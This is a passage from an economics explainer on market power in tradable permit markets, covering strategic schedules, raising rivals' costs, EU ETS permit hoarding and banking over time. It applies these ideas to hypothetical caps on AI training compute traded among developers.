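The simplest case has *n* traders whose marginal values fall at the same rate. Trader *i* values its first additional permit at vᵢ, and each further permit is worth μ less. If it buys qᵢ permits (qᵢ is negative if it sells), its marginal value becomes vᵢ − μqᵢ. A price-taker would trade until this equalled the price p, so its schedule would be qᵢ = (vᵢ − p)/μ.

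A large trader also counts its price impact, λ. It stops when

vᵢ − μqᵢ = p + λqᵢ, so qᵢ = (vᵢ − p)/(μ + λ).

The price impact depends on how the other traders respond. If trader *i* buys one more permit, the other n − 1 traders have to give it up between them. Each of them gives up 1/(μ + λ) permits when the price rises by one unit, so together they give up (n − 1)/(μ + λ). To get one permit out of them, the price must rise by

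λ = (μ + λ)/(n − 1), which gives λ = μ/(n − 2).

Substituting this into the schedule gives

qᵢ = (n − 2)/(n − 1) × (vᵢ − p)/μ.

At any price, every trader bids to buy or sell the same fraction, (n − 2)/(n − 1), of the quantity it would as a price-taker. This reduces purchases and sales in the same proportion, so the market still clears at the competitive price, which is the average of the vᵢ.

The share of the gains from trade that is lost is smaller than the share of trade that is lost, because the last few permits traded in an efficient market bring little gain. With linear marginal values, the lost share of the gains is the square of the lost share of trade, or 1/(n − 1)².

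| Number of traders | Price impact | Share of efficient trade made | Share of gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | μ | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | μ/2 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | μ/3 | 75% | 6.25% |
| 6 | μ/4 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | μ/8 | 89% | 1.2% |

With two traders the price impact would be infinite, so this equilibrium does not exist. Du and Zhu (2016) show in *Bilateral Trading in Divisible Double Auctions* that two traders can still reach equilibria with curved schedules, but they trade less than the efficient amount.

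### A correct price in an inefficient market

Suppose five developers hold training-compute allowances, and each further allowance is worth $1 million less to its holder than the one before. The table shows what happens when they trade by schedule. Values are in millions of dollars.

| Developer | Value of first additional allowance | Efficient trade | Actual trade | Marginal value after actual trade |
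|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | buys 4 | buys 3 | 11 |
| B | 12 | buys 2 | buys 1.5 | 10.5 |
| C | 10 | none | none | 10 |
| D | 8 | sells 2 | sells 1.5 | 9.5 |
| E | 6 | sells 4 | sells 3 | 9 |

The price is $10 million in both cases. The developers gain $18.75 million from trading instead of the $20 million they could have gained. A regulator who knew the competitive price would find nothing wrong with the actual one, even though an allowance is worth $11 million to A at the margin and only $9 million to E. To detect the problem, the regulator would need to know the developers' marginal values, or how much they would have traded in a competitive market.

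In Hahn's model, a large seller raises the price and a large buyer lowers it, but here sellers push the price up as strongly as buyers push it down.

### Why the prediction is fragile

Montero doubts that the price result would hold if firms had more freedom in choosing their schedules. Malueg and Yates let firms shift their schedules up or down but not change the slope. If firms could also choose the slope, Montero expects many equilibria, including the perfectly competitive one. Economists who found a gap between firms' marginal costs and the price could not then tell how much of it came from the initial allocation of permits, so it would be hard for them to advise a regulator on how to allocate permits.

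Du and Zhu partly answer this by looking for schedules that no trader would want to change even after learning everyone else's private information. When four or more traders have identical preferences, only the straight-line schedules derived above pass this test, provided that schedules are smooth and demand falls as the price rises. The same is true of three traders if each one's value depends only on its own information. The test is demanding, and it narrows down the equilibria only because traders are uncertain about one another's values, so a few developers that know each other's plans well might settle on other schedules.

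The prediction also depends on the trading rules. In *Strategic trade in pollution permits*, Dickson and MacKenzie (2016) object that schedule models have an unexplained market maker set the price, and they use a "trading post" instead. Sellers put permits into a pool, buyers put in money, and the price is the total money divided by the total number of permits. Each buyer receives permits in proportion to the money it put in.

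In this market the price generally differs from the competitive one, and some firms that would sell under competition buy instead. Trade can also fail completely. With two identical sellers and two identical buyers, a seller's marginal revenue is half the price, because offering one more permit lowers the price. A buyer's effective cost for one more permit is twice the price. The firms will therefore trade only if a permit is worth more than four times as much to the buyers as to the sellers.

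The five developers in the table would not trade under these rules, because even A values its first additional allowance at only 2.3 times E's value. If they submitted schedules instead, they would achieve 94% of the possible gains. Schedules are probably closer to how a real exchange works, since a schedule amounts to a set of limit orders, each an offer to trade a stated quantity at a stated price.

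Trading rules can also remove the loss. In *Subsidy Schemes in Double Auctions*, Chen and Zhang (2020) show how an exchange could charge every trader an entry fee and use the money to reward larger trades. In the example above, the exchange would pay each developer $125,000 times the square of the number of allowances it traded. The developers would then make the efficient trades, and the exchange could recover the $5 million it paid out by charging each developer a $1 million fee. Developer C would pay the fee and get nothing back, so the developers would have to sign up before they knew how the market would turn out.

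Chen and Zhang find that voluntary fees can cover the subsidies only if no trader expects in advance to be a net buyer or a net seller. This is a looser version of Hahn's remedy, because the allocation has to match each trader's needs only on average. They also warn against letting an exchange that maximises its own revenue set the rules. If traders are alike in advance, such an exchange would discourage trade and eliminate a quarter of the possible gains from trade, however many traders there are.

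### Assumptions that favour the market

Several of the assumptions behind the 6.25% loss with five traders tend to understate it. The model assumes that traders can buy any fraction of a permit. It also ignores rivalry in the product market, which would probably make developers sell fewer allowances than the formula predicts.

The model also assumes that every trader's marginal value has the same slope. Suppose instead that there are two buyers and two sellers, and the sellers' marginal values change three times as fast as the buyers'. A buyer then deals mostly with traders whose schedules are steep, so its orders move the price a lot and it holds back more than a seller does. In the solution to the same equations, each buyer asks for about 51% of what it would as a price-taker at any given price, and each seller offers about 79%. If the first additional permit is worth $20 million to a buyer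 and $8 million to a seller, the price is about $15.9 million, compared with $17 million in a competitive market, and each trader exchanges 2.1 permits instead of the efficient 3.

Finally, the formula assumes that each trader knows what a permit is worth to it. Developers might be unsure how much further training will improve their models, and treat their competitors' bids as evidence. Du and Zhu allow for this by giving each trader's own estimate a weight of α in its value and the average of the others' estimates a weight of 1 − α. Their formulas imply that *n* traders make the same share of the efficient trades as nα traders who rely only on their own estimates. With α at 0.6, five developers would make only half of the efficient trades, as three such traders would. With α at 0.4 or below, five developers have no straight-line equilibrium.

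However, Yates, Doyle and colleagues (2013) applied a model of this kind to North Carolina's Neuse River in *Market power, private information, and the optimal scale of pollution permit markets*. They found that the market's structure had little effect on its performance, and that market power combined with private information could even lead to lower total costs than competition.

### Two buyers and two sellers in the laboratory

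An experiment at Tohoku University in Japan in 2011 tested a market with no small traders. Matsukawa, Tanaka and Managi describe it in *An Experimental Analysis of Bilateral Oligopoly in Emissions Trading Markets*. Two buyers and two sellers traded permits in a double auction for ten periods, without knowing how many there would be. The experimenters ran eight sessions of each of five treatments. The competitive price was always 130, but the slopes of the marginal abatement costs and the initial allocations varied.

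| Treatments | Side with the flatter marginal abatement cost | Observed price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Buyers | Below 130 in every period |
| 3 | Neither | Close to 130 in most periods |
| 4 and 5 | Sellers | Above 130 in every period |

The theory predicts this pattern, because the side with the flatter curve has more market power. The initial allocation also affected the price. Every trader started with the same number of permits in treatments 1, 3 and 4. Unequal allocations pushed the price even lower in treatment 2 than in treatment 1, and even higher in treatment 5 than in treatment 4. Tanaka, Matsukawa and Managi (2019) report the same effect of the slopes in the published version, *An experimental investigation of bilateral oligopoly in emissions trading markets*.

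In most of the earlier double-auction experiments, which had one large trader or a few sellers facing several smaller buyers, prices moved towards the competitive level. In the Tohoku experiment, prices settled away from that level whenever the slopes differed. A double auction may therefore be a weaker safeguard when every trader is large. However, Matsukawa and colleagues' main test found no statistically significant difference between the final prices and the model's predictions, and with eight sessions per treatment it could easily have missed a moderate one.

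The equal-slope treatment is the most informative about whether prices work as a warning sign. Its price was close to the competitive level, but its efficiency in the last period was close to the reduced level the model predicted. Efficiency matched the prediction in every treatment except the fifth.

A second experiment gives the theory weaker support. In *Bilateral Oligopoly in Pollution Permit Markets*, Schnier, Doyle and colleagues (2014) had participants trade by schedule, as in Malueg and Yates's model. Participants understood that they could gain by misstating their needs, but they misstated them less than predicted. Efficiency did not depend on the size of the market, whereas under the formula it should rise as traders are added. Sometimes one side got more of the gains than the theory allowed. The formula is probably better at predicting the direction of the distortion than its size.

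### Governments as single large traders

A market with thousands of small firms can still have only a few large traders if governments control what the firms do. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Russia received a fifth of the permits and the United States a third. Montero points out that a government could give its permits to domestic firms, let them trade freely, and still move the world price through taxes and subsidies.

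An export charge can lead a country of many small firms to sell as many permits as a single large seller would, though none of the firms has market power. In the earlier example of Hahn's model, a large seller that starts with both permits sells 2/3 of a permit at a price of 4/3. Suppose the seller is instead a country of many small firms with the same total abatement costs, and the government charges 2/3 for each permit exported. The firms keep 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3 per permit, so they cut emissions until their marginal cost is 2/3, which frees exactly 2/3 of a permit for export.

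A country that buys permits can lower the world price by subsidising clean but expensive technology, such as some renewable energy, so that its firms need fewer permits. These policies are hard to challenge because they have respectable purposes. Montero notes that an export charge that paid for research into cleaner technology would be hard to oppose. Even an economist with good data might be unable to tell whether a government wanted to move the price or was responding to domestic politics.

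A country's share of the permits is a poor guide to its share of the trade. In Godal's competitive simulation, the United States made 61% of all purchases despite receiving a third of the permits, and Russia made 60% of all sales with its fifth. Godal also simulated the market without the United States and Australia, whose governments had said they would not ratify the treaty. Russia and Ukraine had so many spare permits that the competitive price was zero. When Russia, Ukraine, the EU and Japan all used their market power, the price was about $53 a tonne in Godal's model without a separate fringe. The whole price came from market power. (Agreements between governments could change the outcome again: Godal and Meland, in *Coalition formation and strategic permit trade under the Kyoto Protocol*, found that a cartel of sellers would not pay but that coalitions of sellers and buyers would.)

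Suppose the United States and China held national compute caps, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, and that developers could trade only within their own country. Eight similar developers in a single market would lose about 2% of the gains from trade, by the formula above. If they were split into two markets of four, they would lose 11% of the gains available within each country and all the gains from cross-border trade.

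If allowances could be traded across the border and each government controlled its country's total exports or imports, the two governments would in effect be the only traders in the international market. Adding developers in either country would not make that market competitive. The straight-line equilibrium doesn't exist with two traders, so the governments would probably negotiate the price.

Either government might also block sales for national security reasons, which would make its motives even harder to judge than in a carbon market. The importing country's government could subsidise research into training methods that need less compute. This would look like ordinary science policy, but it would also lower the price its developers paid for foreign allowances.

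## Using permits to raise rivals' costs and product prices

In Hahn's model, a large trader cares about the permit price only because it buys or sells permits. But most permit holders also sell a product, such as electricity, whose price depends partly on what permits cost. A large trader may therefore also push up the permit price to make its rivals pay more and produce less, or simply to raise the product price by raising everyone's costs. Even a firm that has to buy permits can then gain when they become more expensive.

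### Excluding rivals

In 1989, William Misiolek and Harold Elder described the first motive by applying earlier work on raising rivals' costs. A firm does this when it makes an input more expensive or scarcer for competitors so that it can gain in the product market. Suppose a large power company keeps a permit it would otherwise have sold. The permit price rises and smaller power companies cut their output. The large company can then sell more electricity or charge more for it, but it gives up the money from selling the permit.

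According to *Exclusionary Manipulation of Carbon Permit Markets* (Carlén 2002), a large firm profits from using permits to raise rivals' costs as long as the product price rises by more than the firm's own average cost does. That is more likely when the firm's trades move the permit price a lot, when rivals' output is sensitive to that price, when rivals are slow to expand as the product price rises, and when customers can't easily do without the product.

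A large seller in Hahn's model already sells too few permits, and the exclusion motive makes it sell even fewer. A large buyer buys too few, and the same motive makes it buy more, which brings it closer to the efficient amount. A very strong motive can make it buy more than that amount, as Hintermann (2011) notes in *Market Power, Permit Allocation and Efficiency in Emission Permit Markets*.

Later economists extended the idea to markets with several large firms. Von der Fehr (1993), in *Tradable emission rights and strategic interaction*, analysed when such firms could use permits to exclude rivals or drive them out. Eftichios Sartzetakis found in 1997 that raising rivals' costs becomes more profitable as regulation gets stricter. The effect on society was ambiguous, because some output may move to a firm that produces more cheaply or pollutes less. In another paper that year, Sartzetakis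 concluded that even a manipulated permit market would be better overall than conventional regulation without trading.

With only two firms, each may try to raise the other's costs. *Emission Permits Trading And Downstream Strategic Market Interaction* models a case in which one firm sets the permit price and both then choose their output. In this model, the permit price always exceeds both firms' marginal abatement costs. Fershtman and de Zeeuw (2013), in *Possible Inefficiencies in a Duopoly Trading Emission Permits*, show that two firms can also use permit trades to commit to a different outcome in the product market. Allowing trade may then reduce output, raise prices and shift production to the firm with higher costs.

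### Profiting from a higher product price

The second motive is to raise product prices, which a firm can do without harming its rivals. If permits become more expensive and every firm charges customers more, the rivals may gain too. Hintermann worked out when a firm profits from pushing up the permit price for this purpose.

Suppose a firm produces *y* units, uses *e* permits and received *a* of them free. Let θ be the pass-through, the amount by which the product price rises when the permit price rises by $1. That $1 rise increases the firm's revenue by θy and its net permit bill by e − a. The firm will also adjust its output and permit use, but for a small price change this hardly affects its profit, because it had already chosen the most profitable levels. Its profit therefore changes by

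θy − (e − a),

which is positive when

a > e − θy.

The right side is Hintermann's threshold. For example, if a firm uses 100 permits, produces 150 units and has a pass-through of 0.5, its threshold is 100 − 75 = 25 free permits. If it gets 60 free permits, it has to buy 40, so a $1 rise in the permit price costs it $40 and adds $75 to its revenue, for a gain of $35. If it gets only 10, it has to buy 90 and loses $15. In Hahn's model the threshold would be 100, because without a product market every buyer wants a lower permit price.

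Small firms above the threshold also gain from a higher permit price, but only a large trader can do something about it. Its condition for choosing how many permits to use becomes

C′ = p + p′ × (e − a − θy),

where C′ is its marginal abatement cost, p the permit price and p′ its price impact. Above the threshold, the term in brackets is negative. The firm stops cutting emissions while its marginal abatement cost is still below the permit price, so it keeps too many permits. At the threshold it behaves like a price-taker. A regulator who wanted to remove its incentive to move the permit price would therefore have to give it fewer permits than it needs, whereas Hahn's remedy is to give it exactly what it needs.

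Hintermann first derived the threshold for a firm with market power in both markets. Such a firm also distorts the product price, and the permit allocation that would correct this is smaller than the one that corrects the permit price, so no single allocation can do both. *Market power in emission permit markets* (Hintermann, 2015) later showed that the incentive to raise the permit price remains even if the firm doesn't hold back output to raise the product price. The firm only needs some power over the permit price and enough pass-through to the product price.

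The threshold can be negative. If the firm in the example produced 250 units with the same 100 permits, its threshold would be 100 − 125 = −25. Even if it bought all 100 permits at auction, it would gain $25 from each $1 rise in the permit price. The threshold is negative whenever a firm uses fewer permits per unit of output than the pass-through. In electricity markets, a coal or gas plant usually sets the price, so the price reflects that plant's permit costs. A company with many nuclear plants receives the higher price for all its electricity but needs few permits.

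Full auctioning therefore weakens the motive to raise permit prices but doesn't necessarily remove it. Under free allocation, a firm gains an extra $1 for every free permit it holds each time the permit price rises by $1, and full auctioning removes that gain. In a model with two competing producers, *Tradeable Emission Permits and Command and Control under Imperfect Competition* also finds that auctions are more efficient than free allocation when one firm can set the permit price.

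### When permit trade doesn't change

Montero gives an example in which a regulator would fail to detect exclusion by checking whether large firms buy more permits, or sell fewer, than expected.

A large firm and a fringe have identical costs, and each unit of output creates one unit of pollution unless the producer cleans it up. There are 2 permits, one for each side. The table compares a competitive product market with one in which the large firm uses its market power. The last row is calculated from Montero's cost curves.

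| | Competitive product market | Large firm uses its market power |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm's output | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| Fringe's output | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Permits traded | 0 | 0 |
| Permit price | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| Product price | 6.00 | 6.23 |
| Large firm's marginal abatement cost | 2.00 | 1.43 |

The large firm wants to keep permits from the fringe, but two effects make it want to sell more. It produces less to raise the product price, so it needs fewer permits. The permit price also falls less when the firm sells, because the fringe uses some of the extra permits to expand output. Together, these two effects exactly cancel the motive to withhold permits. Montero gets the same result when one side starts with 1.5 permits and the other with 0.5. The side with more permits sells a third of a permit whether or not the large firm uses its power in the product market.

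Montero acknowledges that the exact offset is partly due to the set-up. It depends on the two sides having the same costs. If the fringe's marginal abatement cost rises twice as fast as the large firm's, the same equations imply that the large firm buys about 0.05 permits when it starts with the efficient number, 0.7. If the large firm's marginal cost rises twice as fast instead, it sells permits. These effects are so small that they could easily go unnoticed in noisy trading data.

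The example also shows why permit purchases alone are weak evidence of market power. Some of the biggest buyers in the American sulfur permit market sold electricity in concentrated markets, but Montero doesn't think this shows that they had market power in both permits and electricity. A regulator would learn more by comparing the permit price with the large firm's marginal abatement cost, though that cost is hard to observe.

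### The first phase of the EU market

The best field evidence on the product-price motive comes from the first phase of the EU Emissions Trading System, from 2005 to 2007. Governments issued 6,868 million permits, mostly for free, but emissions were only 6,215 million tonnes. Firms couldn't keep the 653 million spare permits for the next phase, so with hindsight the price should have been close to zero. Brokers had expected a price of about €5, but it was above €20 for much of the phase and passed €30 in April 2006.

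Before April 2006, firms didn't know there was a surplus. A firm that ended up short would have to pay €40 for each missing permit and also hand over a permit from the next phase, so even a moderate risk of shortage could justify a high price. When the first verified emissions figures revealed the surplus, the price dropped by 54% in four days. But it recovered and stayed between €15 and €18 for about six months before falling to a few cents in 2007.

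Calford, Heinzel and Betz (2010), in *Initial Allocation Effects in Permit Markets with Bertrand Output Oligopoly*, offer an explanation for the price recovery. In their model, large power companies can pass permit costs on to customers, so they can profit by holding unused permits to keep the price up despite an overall surplus. They also suggest that the price didn't rise further because companies with many coal plants had a reason to keep it below roughly €18.50, the level at which gas plants would have become cheaper to run than coal plants.

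A less suspicious explanation is that many small firms had spare permits but didn't sell them. By April 2006, the installations that had traded at least once held only 51% of the permits. The power companies, which needed to buy, therefore faced a supply much smaller than the official surplus. This could have kept the price up without any manipulation, though it would also have made manipulation easier.

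### Idle permits at the power companies

In a later paper, Hintermann looks for manipulation by the ten electricity firms with the highest emissions. A €1 rise in the permit price probably raised the price of a megawatt-hour of electricity by €0.40 to €1, with a central estimate of €0.70. Even if the increase was only €0.40, all ten firms had more free permits than their thresholds, so all gained from a higher permit price, although most were net buyers.

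The firms' marginal abatement costs and the competitive price were unknown, so Hintermann used permit holdings to test whether any firm acted on this. A temporary surplus is weak evidence, since a firm may buy permits early in the year and use them later. Hintermann therefore counted a net buyer as having excess holdings only if, at some point, its permits exceeded its emissions for the whole three-year phase. Net sellers also had to have a surplus at the end of the phase, because they might already have agreed to sell spare permits for later delivery.

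Six firms met the definition: RWE, E.ON, Vattenfall, EdF, Suez and EnBW. ENEL, Endesa, CEZ and Iberdrola did not. The table gives the results for the six, in millions of tonnes or permits, with thresholds based on the central estimate of pass-through.

| Firm | Emissions | Free permits | Threshold | Surplus at the end | Net trade in the final months | Held more than precaution would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
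| RWE | 443 | 414 | −6 | 11.0 | Bought | Yes |
| E.ON | 292 | 257 | −127 | 5.5 | Bought | No |
| Vattenfall | 263 | 272 | −92 | 3.4 | Sold | Yes |
| EdF | 174 | 166 | −1,029 | 6.8 | Bought | No |
| Suez | 161 | 146 | −166 | 1.4 | Sold | Not tested |
| EnBW | 43 | 44 | −111 | 1.4 | Sold | Not tested |

The firms might have been speculating. A firm that expected prices to rise would buy early and sell before the permits expired. Hintermann checked transfers in December 2007, March 2008 and April 2008, when most contracts for delivery at the end of the phase would have come due. RWE, E.ON and EdF were net buyers in those months, which doesn't fit speculation. The other three were net sellers but kept part of their surplus, so speculation could explain only some of their holdings.

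The firms might also have been holding extra permits in case their emissions turned out higher than expected. To test this, Hintermann predicted how much electricity four of the firms would generate from fossil fuels, converted this into emissions, and repeated the forecast for each quarter from July 2006 to October 2007. A cautious firm might hold enough permits to cover its emissions with 95% probability. RWE and Vattenfall held more than that at several dates, and E.ON and EdF never did. Suez and EnBW published too little data to test.

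RWE and Vattenfall may stand out partly because their emissions were easier to forecast. They burned a lot of lignite, a type of coal whose use varies less than that of hard coal or gas, so a cautious firm would have needed only a small reserve. EdF published only annual figures, so the forecast of its emissions was very imprecise and allowed for a large reserve. The test is therefore weak evidence that EdF did not exercise market power.

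At the central pass-through rate, RWE gained about €420 million for each €1 increase in the average permit price over the three years. At €20 each, its 11 million spare permits would have cost €220 million. On these figures, holding them would have paid off if doing so raised the average price by slightly more than 50 cents.

But the six firms' final surpluses total only 29.5 million permits, less than 5% of the market's surplus. The firms could have moved the price much only if most others weren't selling. The market was also unconcentrated by the usual measure. On the scale used for merger control, Hintermann's concentration index is about 200 for all permits, or 800 counting only installations that had traded by April 2006. Both are well below the American threshold of 1,800.

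Hintermann considers manipulation a likely explanation for RWE and Vattenfall and a possible one for the other four, but doesn't claim to have proved it. Nobody can observe what the firms expected when they bought the permits. The data also don't distinguish immediate purchases from deliveries under contracts signed long before. Some firms may have misjudged their needs because the market was new. Montero listed the EU market in 2009 among those where market power had never been an issue. Hintermann's results are a good reason to doubt that view, but not enough to reject it.

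### Experiments with a product market

Experimenters can observe costs directly, so they can tell manipulation from caution more easily. Jamie Brown-Kruse, Steven Elliott and Robert Godby ran an early test in 1995, and Godby later ran a similar one. In both, one large producer competed with several small ones. Participants first traded permits in a double auction and then sold their output at a single price. Only the large producer knew the other producers' costs.

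Carlén suspected that this design made exclusion too easy. The small producers had to settle their permit holdings before they knew the product price, whereas real firms can usually produce first and surrender permits later. Carlén used the same costs but let permit trading continue for three minutes after the electricity market closed, and producers paid a penalty for missing permits. Electricity also traded in a double auction, and all participants received good estimates of each other's costs.

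The large producer started with all 10 permits, as in Godby's single-seller sessions. The table shows averages for the last two periods of each experiment and the predictions for competition and exclusion. Carlén's product price is the closing price.

| | Competition | Exclusion | Brown-Kruse, Elliott and Godby | Godby | Carlén |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits held by the large producer | 6–7 | 9 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
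| Average permit price | 105–110 | 180 | 194 | 169 | 121 |
| Product price | 120–125 | 185 | 182 | 182 | 130 |
| Total output | 15 | 12 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 14.0 |

The results of the first experiment came close to the exclusion prediction. In Godby's experiment, prices were high and output was low, but the large producer kept no more permits than it would have under competition. In Carlén's experiment, the permit market looked nearly competitive, but the large producer still held back electricity, producing 7.8 units instead of the competitive 9 or 10. The double auction therefore didn't remove its power in the product market.

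Carlén changed several things at once, including the participants' pay and the description of their task, so we can't tell from the experiment which change mattered. Each experiment also had only three sessions. In Carlén's, the small producers as a group lost money in 10 of the 15 periods. Carlén suggests that many of them had no profitable trades to make and traded anyway, which may have distorted the results.

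High efficiency doesn't rule out manipulation here, because the best and worst outcomes differ so little in efficiency. With these costs, a market with exclusion would achieve 93% of the competitive gains, while one with no permit trading and a competitive product market would achieve 94%. Permit trading can therefore be slightly less efficient than no trading if the large producer uses it to exclude rivals.

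### Keeping allowances from a rival developer

An AI developer might refuse to sell a training-compute allowance to a rival in order to delay the rival's next model. Holding several allowances idle could be worthwhile, but the developer gives up whatever the rival would have paid for them.

Suppose a leading developer has 10 spare allowances, and a rival needs all 10 to start a training run on time. Without them, the rival's model will be three months late. If each month of delay is worth $50 million to the leader, the leader won't sell for less than $150 million. If each month costs the rival $40 million, the rival will pay at most $120 million, so the allowances stay idle. But if each month costs the rival $60 million, it will pay up to $180 million, and both gain from a sale at $165 million.

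Refusing to sell permits is profitable only if the rival's delay is worth more to the leader than it costs the rival. This is most likely when the two models are close substitutes, because competition after a sale would force prices down. The leader could then lose more than the rival gained, with customers getting the difference. A sale is more likely if the models would serve mostly different customers.

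The length of the delay matters just as much. A few idle allowances could hold up an entire training run if the rival needs a fixed amount of compute and has no other seller. If it can train a slightly smaller model, use a more efficient method or buy from someone else, the delay may be too short to justify the cost. When several developers compete with the rival, all of them benefit from the delay but only the one holding the allowances pays for it, so each would prefer that another developer hold them.

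The analysis by Calford and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. In their long-run model, firms choose their technology and capacity, buy permits and then compete on price. A firm that buys permits it won't use wastes its money, because its rival can still buy all it needs and both firms have already paid for their permits by the time they set prices. AI developers also pay for training before they sell access to a model. This argument would fail if the cap were so tight that the rival couldn't get enough permits at any reasonable price.

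A tight cap makes idle allowances more expensive to hold, and in the short-run model of Calford and colleagues, a stricter cap makes them less likely. But a tight cap also makes each allowance kept from a rival more damaging, as Sartzetakis's result suggests. A developer could avoid much of the cost of idle allowances by using the extra ones to train more than it would if it weren't trying to hold back a rival, and a rule against idle allowances would not cover this.

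Under a cap on training, developers would probably have only a weak motive to push up allowance prices in order to raise product prices. A power company needs more permits for each extra megawatt-hour from a coal plant, but a developer doesn't need more training allowances to answer one more query. A higher allowance price would therefore have little effect on the price of using existing models. It could raise prices later if it led to fewer or weaker competing models, but that increase would come from excluding rivals.

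Under a cap on inference like the one Bornstein and Bedi propose, by contrast, every query would use part of an allowance, so suppliers would probably pass much of the allowance price on to customers. Large companies would also receive many free allowances, which could easily put them above Hintermann's threshold. A developer that needed less computing power per query than the supplier that sets the market price might gain from high allowance prices even if it had to buy all its allowances.

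Carlén's experiment suggests that the deadline for surrendering allowances could matter too. If developers could train first and surrender allowances at the end of the year, a rival could start its run on schedule and look for the missing allowances later. It would still need a seller, but the penalty for a shortfall would limit what the seller could charge. A regulator worried about dangerous training runs would probably require allowances before the run begins, because it can't undo the training. That would make it easier for a large holder to delay a competitor.

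## Hoarding permits over time

A developer may hold spare allowances to delay a competitor, but it may also need them for a larger training run next year or doubt that it could buy more at short notice. Firms in most permit markets hold unused permits for innocent reasons, so a regulator can't identify hoarding from the number of permits alone.

### Four reasons to hold permits

Firms bank permits when they expect to be short later, usually because the cap will tighten. They also keep extra permits as a precaution when they are unsure of their needs or of the supply. Speculators hold permits because they expect the price to rise. A large trader may also withhold permits to keep the price up or to deny them to a rival.

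| Reason for holding | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary banking | Holdings match the firm's own expected shortfall and fall when the shortfall arrives |
| Precaution | Small firms do it too, and holdings shrink as needs and supply become clearer |
| Speculation | The firm holds more than it could need and sells once the price has risen |
| Strategic withholding | The firm is large and keeps permits that are worth less to it than the market price |

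The most useful comparison is between the holder's marginal abatement cost and the price. A price-taker's marginal cost equals the price, whatever its reason for holding permits, while a large trader that withholds permits has a marginal cost below the price. But a firm that dislikes trading also has a marginal cost below the price. If small firms with surpluses also refuse to sell, market power can't be their reason, because their sales wouldn't move the price.

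Regulators usually have to rely on holdings and the timing of sales, as Hintermann did in the EU market. Such evidence is often ambiguous. In Southern California's market for nitrogen oxide permits, Holland and Moore found that some plants held more permits than their competitive model could explain. Montero suggests market power as a possible reason but calls this speculation.

### Why competitive prices rise at the interest rate

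Suppose the interest rate is 10% and a permit costs $100 today. If traders expect a price of $105 next year, anyone with a spare permit does better to sell it now and earn $10 in interest. These sales push today's price down. If traders expect $120, they buy permits to store, which pushes today's price up. Ignoring risk, the price settles only when traders expect it to be 10% higher next year.

The economist Harold Hotelling derived this rule in 1931 for resources such as oil, which an owner can sell now or leave in the ground. It applies to permits as long as price-takers are banking them. Once the bank runs out, the price depends on each year's supply and demand and may rise more slowly or not at all.

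A steadily rising price is therefore no sign of manipulation. It is more suspicious if a large firm keeps a big bank of permits when their price is expected to rise more slowly than the interest rate, because a price-taker would sell. Even then, the firm might be keeping them as a precaution.

### A large seller can wait, but a large buyer can't

*Market Power in an Exhaustible Resource Market* (Liski and Montero, 2008) combines Hotelling's rule with Hahn's model of one large trader and a fringe. In the model, the regulator issues a generous stock of permits at the start and a smaller, constant number each year after that. Firms save part of the stock and use it up gradually.

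If the large trader receives more of the stock than it would use in a competitive market, it becomes a seller. As in Hahn's model, it sets its marginal revenue equal to its marginal abatement cost. It spreads its sales over time so that its marginal revenue, rather than the price, rises at the interest rate. It therefore sells too few permits early on. Small firms that hold permits benefit from the high price and run out first. After that, the large trader holds all the remaining banked permits, and the price rises more slowly than the interest rate.

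Montero gives an example in which the large trader and the fringe would each emit 2 units a year without a cap. Each receives 1 permit a year and has a marginal abatement cost equal to the number of units it cuts. There is also an initial stock of 5 permits, and the interest rate is 10%. The sole seller receives the whole stock, and the sole buyer receives none.

| | Competitive market | Sole buyer | Sole seller |
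|---|---|---|---|
| Opening price | 0.449 | 0.429 | 0.694 |
| Years until the bank runs out | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Efficiency loss | none | 7% | 28% |

The sole seller raises the opening price by 55%. Its behaviour follows from two equations. When the fringe buys x permits a year it has to cut 1 − x units, so the price is 1 − x and the seller's marginal revenue is 1 − 2x. Setting this equal to the seller's marginal abatement cost, c, gives

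x = (1 − c)/2 and p = (1 + c)/2.

The seller's marginal cost starts at about 0.39 and grows by 10% a year until it reaches 1, when the bank runs out. The price grows by less than 3% a year at first, but it starts at 0.694, so the seller is initially holding permits that are worth more to everyone else than to itself.

The percentages for efficiency loss overstate the damage. They appear to count abatement costs only until the bank runs out, which happens later when a participant has market power. If both totals cover the same nine and a half years, the same cost curves give a loss of about 3% with a sole seller and less with a sole buyer. The main effect is that the fringe pays much more for its permits in the early years.

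The sole buyer has far less influence. In a competitive market it would buy 2.5 permits from the stock. If it could trade only once, it would buy 1.44 and pay a low price. But its bank would then run out before year six, and it would want to buy more. The small firms know this, so they refuse to sell cheaply at the start and wait for the buyer to come back. The buyer can't credibly promise to keep buying little, because it would later gain by breaking the promise. Liski and Montero found that this removes the buyer's power entirely, but in Montero's later calculation the buyer keeps a little.

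This makes the initial allocation easier to get right than in Hahn's model, where moving too many permits from a large seller to small firms can turn the seller into a powerful buyer. When firms can bank permits, such a transfer only reduces market power. Liski and Montero see this as a further argument for auctions, because a large firm that starts without permits has to buy them.

A surplus today doesn't necessarily give a firm market power either, because the firm may need the permits later. Liski and Montero illustrate this with the countries of the former Soviet Union under the Kyoto Protocol. For 2010 alone, those countries could have raised the carbon price from $11 to about $20 a ton by acting together. If they could bank permits until 2050 and allocations later fell by 2% a year, they would need every permit they received and would have no market power. If allocations fell by only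 1% a year and other countries supplied fewer offset credits, they would receive about 12% more permits than they needed and could raise the price.

### Four large holders of sulfur permits

Researchers can check for this kind of power in the American sulfur dioxide market. Four electricity companies, American Electric Power, Southern Company, FirstEnergy and Allegheny Power, together received 43% of the permits for 1995–99. Firms saved many permits in those years because the cap was due to tighten in 2000.

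Liski and Montero added up the permits each company received and subtracted its emissions. In their theory, a company can push the price up only if it has a surplus over the whole period until the market's banked permits run out, which they expected to happen around 2012. They used actual emissions up to 2003 and projections after that. The table gives the cumulative surplus or shortfall in millions of permits.

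| | By 1999 | By 2003 | By 2012 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Electric Power | 0.81 | −0.70 | −3.41 |
| Southern Company | 2.18 | 1.16 | −0.46 |
| All four companies | 5.26 | 1.11 | −6.08 |
| Whole market | 11.65 | 6.47 | 0.58 |

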